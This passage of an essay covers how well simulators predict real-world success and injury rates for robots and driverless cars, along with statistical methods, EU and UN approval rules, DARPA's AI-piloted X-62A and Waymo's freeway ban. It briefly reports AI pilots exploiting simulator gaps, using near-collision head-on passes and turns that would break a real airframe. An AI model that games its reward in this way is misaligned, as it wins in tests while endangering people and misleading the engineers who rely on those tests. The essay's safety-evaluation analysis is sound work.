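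Brief training on data from the best simulator raised that simulator's rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. With five policies, swapping two neighbouring policies in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the gain equals about two such swaps. The real results also come from only five attempts per policy for each task and type of change.

Fine-tuning a policy for the simulator changes the network. That is acceptable when the aim is to learn which of several policies is best, but a company that wants to know whether a policy is safe has to test the network it will release. If a fine-tuned copy passes in the simulator, that does not show that the released network is safe.

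### Rankings, success rates and injuries

People use simulated results to support at least three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that one policy is better than another, that a policy will succeed at a certain rate, and that it will injure people at no more than a certain rate.

Most of the robot studies support the claim about rankings. The correlations above come from comparing policies with one another, and success rates can be wrong by half even when the correlation is perfect, as with simulator Y. Even a ranking can depend on details of the test. Kim and colleagues found that an older policy trailed a newer one by 14 percentage points with some wordings of the instruction, but by less than one point with wordings common in its training data.

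The evidence on absolute success rates is weaker. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) tested three robot policies on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and putting two pieces of fruit on a plate, in both a real workspace and a simulated reconstruction of it. The reconstruction ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in five of the six comparisons. With 15 real trials per policy and task, one success changes a rate by nearly 7 points, so each gap amounts to one or two trials. The errors are all in the same direction, though, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

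An error that consistent is fairly harmless, because statisticians can estimate it from paired trials and correct for it, but applying the same correction to every policy is risky. In the sixth comparison, the weakest policy rarely managed the fruit task, and its success rate was the same in simulation and in reality. Adding ten points to every simulated score would have made that policy look better than it was.

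Predicting rare injuries is much harder, and none of these robot studies attempts it. They measure whether the object ended up in the right place. Suppose robot P completes 90% of its tasks and injures someone in one task out of 10,000, while robot Q completes 80% and injures someone in one out of a million. Even if a simulator predicted both success rates exactly, choosing the robot with the higher rate would mean choosing P, which injures people a hundred times as often. P's injuries occur in 0.01% of tasks, too few to noticeably change its success rate.

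To predict injuries on a road, a simulator has to get several things right at once. For each kind of dangerous situation,

injuries per km = (situations per km) × (chance of a collision) × (chance that the collision injures someone)

and the total is the sum over all the kinds. Suppose a car hits 1% of the children who run out in front of it, and half of those collisions cause an injury. If the simulator has a child run out once every 100,000 kilometres, it predicts one injury per 20 million kilometres. If children really run out once every 20,000 kilometres, the true rate is one per 4 million. The simulated brakes, tyres and cameras could all be perfect and the forecast would still be wrong by a factor of five.

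Deliberately difficult tests don't show how often their scenes occur in ordinary driving. Without that frequency, the collision rate in BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, for instance, can't be converted into a rate per kilometre. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point about any set of scenes that testers chose because they expose failures. Information about injuries is often missing too, as it is in Gigaflow, which doesn't simulate them.

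Some newer simulators learn from recordings rather than equations. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a network on video of a robot handling mugs, ropes and boxes. The network predicts the next image from the robot's commands and can keep doing so for more than ten minutes. They report that robot policies' scores in the simulator correlate strongly with their scores on real robots. This approach is promising for objects such as rope, which are hard to describe with equations. However, it is poorly suited to learning about injuries unless the recordings include some, and a responsible laboratory will have very few recordings of injuries.

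Collisions are more common than injuries, so they are a more practical check on part of the forecast. In the survey of driving research, 26 of the 235 studies used collision or crash rates as a measure. If a simulator predicts these rates well across many kinds of situation, there is some reason to trust it, but the claim about injuries still needs evidence on how often those situations arise and how badly people get hurt.

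### Domain randomisation

If designers can't make a simulator match reality exactly, they can train the policy in many slightly different simulators, a method called *domain randomisation*. At the start of each run, the program draws new values for things like friction, mass, sensor noise or lighting, and the policy has to do well across the whole range. Designers hope that reality will fall within that range.

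A car approaching a crossing at 14 metres per second can stop in 10 metres if the friction coefficient is 1.0, so a policy trained only at that value can learn to start braking 10 metres away. On a road where the coefficient is 0.7, the same policy reaches the crossing at nearly 8 metres per second. Training could instead vary the coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, the range in the Tartu simulator. If the policy can't tell how slippery the road is, and the penalty for hitting someone is large enough, it then learns to start braking a little over 14 metres away and stops in time throughout the range.

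The drawback is some unnecessary caution on dry roads. A policy with memory can avoid part of this by estimating the car's grip from its response to earlier braking and adjusting accordingly.

Designers can vary much more than the simulator's physics. Kim and colleagues tested RING, a navigation policy that works on a wide range of real robots. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, randomly varying the robots' bodies and cameras. Gigaflow applies the same idea to drivers by varying their reward weights. Distelzweig and colleagues regard this as an effective answer to the overfitting they found, but note that it took an enormous amount of training and left the designers with the new problem of choosing which range of drivers to include.

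That choice is the main limit of the method. On ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.15, the car that brakes 14 metres from the crossing still enters it at more than 12 metres per second. Training did not prepare the car for ice, yet it would pass any number of simulated tests drawn from the original range. Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in one of their robot-arm policies. Changing the brightness of the simulated scene made little difference, probably because the policy's training had included artificially altered images. Starting the arm in a position that the training data rarely covered clearly reduced its success.

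Widening the range of simulated conditions helps less when the added conditions are rare. As with the rare maze levels, if one run in a thousand takes place on ice, failing all of those runs barely lowers the policy's average reward unless the penalty for a collision is very large. Designers can include icy roads more often than they occur in reality, but the simulated collision rate then no longer predicts the rate in real use.

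Randomisation also can only vary what the simulator contains. For example, randomising the speed, starting point and direction of the Tartu simulator's pedestrians would not make any of them notice an approaching car and step back onto the kerb.

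## How many simulated and real trials are enough

A simulated test can mislead because of chance or because of the simulator's *bias*, a consistent difference from reality. More runs reduce only the error due to chance.

Suppose the delivery robot completes 90% of its trips in a simulator but would complete only 80% in reality. After 20 simulated trips with 18 successes, a *95% confidence interval* runs from 68% to 99%. (The method behind such an interval captures the true value at least 95% of the time.) This interval happens to include the real rate of 80%. After 10,000 simulated trips with 9,000 successes, the interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%, which is far from the real rate. The larger test estimates the robot's success rate in the simulator much more precisely, but anyone who used it as an estimate for the real courtyard would be more confident in a wrong answer.

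*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) shows the benefit of more simulated runs. When the simulated robots started only from the positions used in the real tests, the uncertainty intervals were wide. They became much narrower with 200 random starting positions.

### The rule of three

Serious harm is rare, so a test often ends with no failures at all. If a machine fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

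(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

N × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/N

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the failure rate were any higher, at least one failure would have turned up more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean deliveries, the 95% upper limit on the robot's failure rate is 1%, so the result is consistent with a true rate of one in 200 or one in a million.

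A million simulated car trips with no injuries puts the simulated injury rate below 3 per million trips. If each trip is 10 kilometres long, that limit is about 48 injuries per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the US rates for 2013 as 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The million trips are therefore enough to show that the simulated car injures people less often than human drivers do. The same limit applies to deaths, but it is 44 times the human death rate.

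The trials also have to be independent. If a simulator with no randomness replays the same 1,000 scenes a thousand times each, the million runs count as only 1,000 trials, and the limit is 3 in 1,000.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive on real roads to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Treating each mile as a trial, they found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were similar to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. The same fleet would need 400 years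 to drive that far.

At the speed and price of Gigaflow's training run, simulating 275 million miles would take less than three days and cost about $2,200. Almost all the doubt about a clean simulated record therefore comes from bias rather than chance.

### What today's mileage changes

Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to drive such distances before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, but it did so after releasing its cars. That distance is enough for statistically significant results on serious injuries, though Waymo says it is too little to assess deaths separately.

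In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) called Kalra and Paddock's 2016 paper dated and listed problems with using mileage this way. Every software update or change in the roads and traffic may invalidate earlier experience. The human crash rate also varies a lot with conditions, so companies can pick a flattering comparison. Ladkin (2025) replied that neither the questions nor the calculations had dated, and that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years before the paper.

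Ladkin is right about the arithmetic, although Waymo's injury results show that fleets can now drive far enough to measure some kinds of harm. Koopman's point about software matters more as fleets grow. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every week. A week without a death sets an upper limit of 75 deaths per 100 million miles on that version's death rate, about 70 times the human rate. To claim a lower limit, the company has to assume that the new version is no more dangerous than earlier ones, which it can't test using miles driven with those earlier versions.

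### Searching for failures

Instead of waiting for faults to appear, testers can train the other cars in a simulator to cause a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) had a network control the eight cars nearest to the car under test and gave the network 20 points for each crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, because almost all of its experience was of uneventful driving. Training worked when the researchers discarded the time steps with no near-term risk of a crash, which were 99.3% of the total, a method they call *dense learning*. In one of the resulting crashes, three cars surrounded the test car, one by cutting in ahead, one by changing lanes behind it and one by accelerating.

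Like other deliberately difficult tests, this kind of search finds faults but doesn't give a failure rate, because real drivers rarely act together against another road user. Engineers also have to check each fault outside the simulator, because Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which simulated failures only partly carried over to the physical vehicle.

If a search for failures finds none, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the trials were not random samples of ordinary driving. The car may be very safe, or the search may have missed the situations where the car fails.

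### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* also makes dangerous events common, but it keeps track of how much more common they have become. Let P(*x*) be the probability of a particular run in ordinary traffic and q(*x*) its probability in the altered traffic. Then

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ crashᵢ × P(*x*ᵢ)/q(*x*ᵢ)

where n is the number of runs and crashᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't.

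Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits 2% of the people who do this. The true rate is 2 collisions per million trips, so testers would need about 50 million ordinary trips to see 100 collisions. Now suppose the simulator makes a pedestrian step out on half of all trips. In 10,000 trips, about 5,000 people step out and the car hits about 100 of them. Pedestrians step out 5,000 times as often in the simulator as in reality, so each collision counts as 1/5,000, or 0.0002, of a collision. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 2 per million, and it takes 10,000 trips instead of 50 million.

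For this to work, q must be above zero for every run that could end in a crash in ordinary traffic. If the altered simulator never includes a cyclist on the wrong side of the road, reweighting cannot account for the crashes that such cyclists would cause. P must also be right. If it has the wrong frequency of pedestrians, importance sampling will still give a wrong estimate, even though it needs fewer runs.

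Even when both conditions hold, the method can miss a danger that nobody expected. Suppose the car also has a fault that causes a collision on one in a million trips without a pedestrian. The true rate is then 3 per million. The test includes only about 5,000 trips without a pedestrian, so 99.5% of the time it misses the fault and gives an estimate of about 2. In the other 0.5% of tests, one collision with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 202. The average over many tests is 3, so the method is statistically *unbiased*, but almost every test gives an estimate that is too low.

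Feng and colleagues used dense learning to choose the altered traffic. Most of the simulated cars drove normally, but at selected moments one made a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Crashes occurred in 3 in 1,000 tests in the altered traffic and about one in 6 million in ordinary traffic. After reweighting the results from the altered traffic, the two rates agreed within the experiment's precision.

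The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that this would have taken more than 20 million tests with ordinary traffic.

Feng and colleagues call their estimate "unbiased" because it has the same average as one from the ordinary simulated traffic. They built that traffic from recordings of human driving and took it to represent the real world. It includes other vehicles and the road layout but not the weather. The speed-up therefore greatly reduces the testing needed to limit random error, but it doesn't correct any bias in the simulated traffic.

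Others have built on this work since 2023. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) cites a dense-learning method for generating adaptive test traffic. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) cites a dense-learning method for improving the safety of the cars.

### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

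To correct bias, testers need real trials. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. The team also runs 100 paired trials, in which the robot succeeds 92% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. The pairs show that the simulator is 12 points too generous, so

corrected rate = 90% + (80% − 92%) = 78%

This is lower than the 80% that the team measured in reality because the 100 paired situations happened to be slightly easier than the larger set. The simulator gave 92% on them and 90% over the larger set. Statisticians call the general method *prediction-powered inference*. It uses a few trusted measurements to correct many easily obtained predictions, which here are the simulated runs.

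The uncertainty has two parts, one from each set of trials. A *standard error* is the typical size of the error due to chance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. If the 10,000 runs are separate from the pairs,

(standard error)² = (variance of simulated results)/10,000 + (variance of real minus simulated)/100

The first term is 0.09/10,000, or 0.000009. The second depends on how well the two results agree within each pair. Agreement is highest if the robot fails in reality whenever it fails in simulation, and also in 12 cases where it succeeds in simulation. In this case, the variance of the difference is about 0.106, the second term is 0.00106, more than 100 times the first, and the standard error is 3.3 percentage points.

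Increasing the simulated runs from 10,000 to a million would lower the standard error only from 3.26 to 3.25 points. Increasing the pairs from 100 to 400 would halve it. The table shows what happens if the overall success rates stay the same but individual pairs agree less often.

| Succeeds only in simulation | Succeeds only in reality | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 3.3 points |
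| 14 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 3.8 points |
| 18 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 4.8 points |

The estimate from the 100 real trials alone has a standard error of 4.0 points. In the last row, the simulated and real results are almost unrelated, so combining them makes the estimate worse. Combining them helps only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do.

### SureSim and the savings in real trials

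Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this approach, which they call SureSim, on a real robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They also used up to about 2,100 others that existed only in simulation. They evaluated two policies. One had been trained to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The other, a general-purpose policy called π₀, had received extra training on seven objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

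The researchers calculated how many real trials they would have needed without the simulator to get an interval as narrow as the one they got with 60 paired trials.

| Test | Correlation within pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows use the same policy, robot and simulator, and differ only in whether the hardest starting position is included. The simulator correctly predicted that this position would be harder than the others, but it didn't predict the smaller differences among the remaining three. A team therefore can't measure a simulator's usefulness once and assume that the result will apply to the next test.

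In the four-position test, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 additional simulated runs. A plateau like this suggests that a team has done enough simulation and should spend the rest of its budget on pairs.

SureSim's guarantee requires the paired and additional situations to be random samples from the same population, which rules out choosing the pairs that are easiest to set up. The experiments only approximate this requirement, because the additional objects came from a different collection and the researchers removed those unlike anything in the real set. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose the most informative real trials within a budget of 100. This is sensible, but it changes which situations the team sees, so the simple correction above would need reweighting to stay valid.

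Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, checked the same kind of correction against a larger real test. A robot policy had succeeded in 65% of 300 real trials. Three separate sets of 20 real trials gave estimates of 75%, 55% and 75%. Combining each set with its simulated pairs and 1,000 further simulated runs changed the estimates to 70%, 66% and 71%. The correction reduced the largest error from 10 percentage points to 6, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates from 20 points to 5. However, all three corrected estimates were above 65%, and three sets are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

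Twenty real trials are also very few for comparing policies. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, if two policies are tested 20 times each and their success rates differ by 18 percentage points, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy with the lower score is actually better.

### Stopping whenever the result is clear

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the team fixed the number of trials in advance. If the team recalculates after every trial and stops as soon as the result looks good, a 95% interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-valid* intervals avoid this problem, and *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to make them narrower.

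The method works like a set of bets. For each possible value μ of the true average score, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that μ is wrong. After n real trials with scores y₁ to yₙ, the gambler has

(1 + λ₁(y₁ − μ)) × (1 + λ₂(y₂ − μ)) × … × (1 + λₙ(yₙ − μ))

where λ is the size and direction of each bet, fixed before the trial. If μ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The 95% interval after any trial therefore consists of every μ whose gambler has less than 20.

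The simulators only help to choose the bets. Good simulators lead to bets that eliminate wrong values quickly. The 95% guarantee holds even with bad simulators, although the interval stays wide. The guarantee requires scores with known upper and lower limits, and independent real trials from one unchanging population. It no longer holds if the software is updated halfway through or the conditions change from summer to winter. Chen and Weng provide a proof and some synthetic examples, so it is not yet known how many trials the method saves on a real robot.

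### Certified bounds on the simulation gap

Another approach puts a limit on how far a machine's motion can differ from a prediction. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, start with a simple mathematical model of a robot and a detailed simulator that includes random effects. They calculate a bound on the average difference between the two for each state and command, and then design a controller that works despite differences of that size. The bound takes four steps:

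1. Choose a grid of states that covers everywhere the robot might be.
2. At each grid point, run the simulator many times for every command and average the results.
3. Fit a function that is at least as large as every difference between these averages and the simple model's predictions.
4. Add a margin for chance in the averages and another for the states between grid points.

The margin for chance requires a known limit on how much the simulator's results vary. If the variance of the robot's next position is at most 0.01 square metres, the average of 100 runs at a grid point will be within 10 centimetres of its true value with a probability of at least 99%. The margin between grid points requires the motion to change smoothly, so that nearby states lead to nearby results. A patch of ice with a sharp edge would break that assumption.

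When the researchers tested a controller based on an older bound that ignored the random effects, 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point ended in a collision.

The main limitation is that the bound covers only the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality. If the simulator has the wrong braking rate for wet paving, the robot can still hit the passer-by even though the certificate is mathematically correct.

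### When the harm has never happened

The hardest case is an injury that has never occurred in a real trial. Suppose a simulator predicts 2 injuries per million trips, and the team has run 1,000 paired trips with no injuries in either the real or the simulated version. Every difference between the pairs is zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 2 per million. The usual formula also gives the correction a standard error of zero, which is wrong because 1,000 trips could easily miss an injury that happens once in 2,000. By the rule of three, the pairs rule out only injury rates above 3 per 1,000 trips, which is 1,500 times the estimate. SureSim avoids this error by using intervals that are valid for small samples, but those intervals can't be narrow here.

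Anytime-valid intervals have the same limit. The gambler who bets against a failure rate of *p* can't bet so much that one failure would put them in debt. With the largest bet allowed, each clean trial multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − *p*). One unit grows to 20 after N clean trials when (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, the same equation that gives the rule of three. Even a perfect simulator can't lower the upper bound on the failure rate below about 3/N, because this method uses the simulator only to choose the bets.

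To go lower, a team has to assume something about how the harm happens. The most useful approach is to measure the factors in the injury rate separately. Suppose, as before, that records show a child runs out in front of a car once every 20,000 kilometres and that half of such collisions cause an injury. On a test track, the car then avoids a child-sized dummy in 300 trials out of 300, which puts its chance of a collision below 1%. Multiplying the three figures gives an upper limit of one injury per 4 million kilometres. With road driving alone, a team would need 12 million kilometres without an injury to establish the same limit.

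The saving depends on assumptions that the 300 trials can't test. The dummy has to look and move enough like a child, and the trials have to include the same mix of speeds, light and parked cars as real streets. The two figures from records also contain errors. The limit applies only to children who run out in front of the car. The team needs separate tests for a cyclist who swerves or a person lying in the road, and can't design one for a kind of accident that nobody has thought of.

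## Moving from the simulator to public use

After testing, a developer must decide where the machine may go. The delivery robot might be ready to cross a dry courtyard in daylight with a guard watching, but not to cross it alone in the rain. A claim of readiness should therefore name the software version, the task, the place, the conditions and the highest rate of harm the developer expects.

Engineers call the permitted conditions the *operational design domain*. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to set these conditions and the car to recognise them. They include rain, fog, time of day, lane markings and type of road. A car that reaches the edge of its domain must bring itself to a safe stop. This only works for limits that the car can detect, so a car that fails to detect a lane closure will keep driving.

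The developer's reasons for believing the claim make up the *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Suppose the robot's makers claim that it will injure at most one person per million courtyard trips. They could support this by multiplying three figures, as in the earlier example of children running into the road: someone steps into the robot's path on at most one trip in 1,000, the robot fails to stop for at most one in 100 of these people, and at most one in ten of the collisions causes an injury. If a nursery then opens next to the courtyard, people will step into the robot's path more often, and the case no longer supports the claim, even though the robot hasn't changed.

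### From software tests to limited public use

Developers usually replace the simulator with real parts a few at a time. Lambertenghi and colleagues define three stages that mix real and simulated parts. In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the driving software runs in a simulated world. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing adds physical parts such as the car's own computer. *Vehicle-in-the-loop* testing puts a whole real car in partly or fully virtual surroundings.

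The software stage mostly tests premises 1, 2 and 4 of the five-premise argument: that training produces high-scoring behaviour, that it sacrifices what the score omits, and that a simulator can reveal the errors. The later stages test premise 5, that what is right in the simulator stays right outside it. Limited public use also tests how far a developer can rely on premise 3, since some errors appear only in real use.

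| Stage | What becomes real | Premises tested | A result that should send the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Driving software | 1, 2, 4 | A dangerous drive gets a high score |
| Hardware in the loop | The car's computer | 5 | Braking commands arrive later than in the simulator |
| Vehicle in the loop | Brakes, tyres, steering | 5 | The car stops outside the predicted range |
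| Closed track | Sensors and physical obstacles | 5 | The car misses a dummy that it detected in simulation |
| Supervised road use | Other road users | 5 | The supervisor has to prevent a collision |
| Limited public use | Driving without a supervisor | 3, 5 | An injury, or the same dangerous error twice |

As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, these labels don't specify exactly which parts are real, so a safety case should list the real parts. They also warn that success with a small-scale car, which has real sensors and motors, does not by itself show that a full-size car will behave the same way.

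After a failure, engineers can recreate the scene in the simulator to find out which earlier stage to return to. Suppose the robot hits a dummy on wet paving. If the simulated robot hits it too, either nobody had run that scene or the score penalized the collision too little, so the team needs more scenes or a better objective. If the simulated robot stops in time, the simulator is wrong. The team has to correct it and rerun every earlier test that depended on braking, including those the robot passed.

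### What the EU and UN rules require

Under the EU regulation, approval may draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, but not on simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they are relevant to the car's domain. In one, a pedestrian dummy crosses the car's lane at 5 km/h. Others cover roadworks marked with cones and an officer signalling the car to stop. In a test for excessive caution, the car must not brake hard for something harmless like a manhole lid.

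Simulation is mainly for situations that are hard to stage physically. The manufacturer must show that the simulator's results match physical tests, and that the car will not increase risk compared with manual driving, overall or in any safety-relevant type of situation. Checking each type matters because a low average risk can hide one very dangerous situation.

The regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. Demonstrating that rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, by the rule of three. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each working ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years. That fleet size is realistic because EU law has capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each type of fully automated vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift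 the cap with automated valet parking, where cars park themselves at no more than 30 km/h.

After release, the manufacturer must report safety-critical events without delay and show each year that the cars still perform consistently with the original assessment. Premise 5 therefore needs ongoing checks.

The United Nations has two texts on automated driving. Its vehicle-standards forum established a Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026 with the support of 12 parties, including the United States, China and the EU, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries must now put it into their own law. The other text, UN Regulation 185, would allow countries to recognise each other's approvals, but it is still a draft in December 2026. The UN sent it to governments on 30 July, and it will take effect six months after that date unless more than a fifth of the parties object (United Nations,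 2026).

The shared requirements are that automated vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs also requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs reports that separate talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other vehicle rules have not settled how credible a simulator must be or how large the safety margins should be.

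### What a credibility assessment contains

The EU regulation explains how to judge whether a simulator deserves trust. Much of the assessment comes down to six tasks, shown here for a simulator that tests whether the delivery robot stops in time:

1. *State the purpose.* The simulator covers stops from up to 2 metres per second on flat paving. It does not cover ice.
2. *Rate the stakes.* The team asks how badly people could be hurt if the simulator is wrong, and how much the decision depends on it.
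3. *Check the code.* If the simulator looks for contact only every 0.1 seconds, the robot can move 20 centimetres between checks.
4. *Find the inputs that matter.* A 10% higher speed lengthens the stop by 21%, while a 10% lower braking rate lengthens it by 11%. The colour of the paving has no effect on braking, though it might affect the camera.
5. *Compare with reality.* The team measures real stops and checks that the differences stay within a tolerance chosen beforehand.
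6. *Carry the uncertainty through.* If the speed could be as high as 2.1 metres per second and the braking rate as low as 1.8 m/s², the robot may need 1.23 metres to stop, compared with 1 metre at the nominal values. The safety margin has to cover the difference.

The manufacturer must also record software versions, the origin of the data and the training of the people involved, and put the evidence in a "simulation handbook". An authority may check the handbook or run its own physical tests.

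The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on computer models in medical device submissions similarly recommends stronger evidence when a decision relies more on the model (*model influence*) and when a wrong decision could do more harm (*decision consequence*). A company that simulates stress in a heart valve to choose which version to test on the bench needs less evidence for its model than one that wants to skip the bench test.

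The EU rules require the manufacturer to justify the tolerance between simulated and real results, but they don't set a number, so a lenient tolerance can pass unless the authority challenges it. The assessment is also a weak check on the objective, because a highly credible simulator can accurately show a car doing something dangerous that its score rewards.

Elsewhere, the regulation does limit the car's objectives. When a risk to life is unavoidable, the car may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put its passengers' lives above those of people outside. Manufacturers must explain how the car makes decisions, which would presumably include any reward function used in training. But they may keep confidential analysis on their own premises, where the authority, but not the public, can inspect it.

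### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop AI pilots. In August 2020 it held a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16 fighter jets. The winner, built by the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

The winning agent used a tactic that pilots would not be allowed to use in their own training contests. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It also had perfect information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) noted is never available in real combat. There, a 100-foot error in the opponent's position could turn such a near miss into a crash.

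Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations also had no rules against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a turn that would break a real aircraft, much as the early Tartu cars took bends that no real car could. The developers added such rules before the live flights. The published accounts don't give the reward function or specify whether the rules were penalties, constraints or changes to the simulator.

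AI agents first flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in December 2022. They faced simulated opponents, and a safety pilot was on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without describing them. DARPA had planned to test the agents on smaller aircraft first, but skipped that stage and saved at least a year.

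Engineers changed the software throughout the test flights. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight. Engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. A test-school commander told Defense One (2024) that they could even upload changes while the jet was waiting to take off. Correcting faults this quickly is an advantage, but it also means that no single version built up much of a safety record.

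The X-62A has a separate safety system, so the crew's safety didn't depend on such a record. The system was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the AI, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human pilot. The test school left this system unchanged for the AI flights. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that none of the tests was riskier than normal F-16 flying.

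In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 piloted by a human. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, 20 times the distance of the closest simulated passes in 2020, at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This record does not include interventions by the automatic system.

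DARPA said the X-62A never broke human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense. The results of the dogfights are classified, so outsiders can't compare them with the agents' victories in simulation or see how much the safety rules reduced the agents' performance.

The case is good evidence that simulation can prepare an AI pilot for supervised flight. It is much weaker evidence for unsupervised use, because the argument for safety relied on the automatic limits and the pilots. The same protection would also be harder to provide on a street. Gray said that after the system disconnects the AI, things still seem to get worse for a moment before they improve, and a car two metres from a pedestrian lacks the room for this that an aircraft at altitude usually has.

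Later work addresses the missing comparison. In missile-evasion tests reported by The Aviationist (2026), the team tried algorithms that monitor how closely an AI agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation.

### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxis provide far more evidence from public use. The company wrote in a 2020 paper on its safety methods that it decides whether it is ready to operate in each setting partly by analysing the risks specific to that setting. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes Waymo's expansion as a series of steps that includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

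Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, driven up to the end of June, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence of the cars' safety on the roads they used, but it doesn't show how much of that safety is due to simulation, because the cars also went through track tests, road tests and gradual expansion.

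On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

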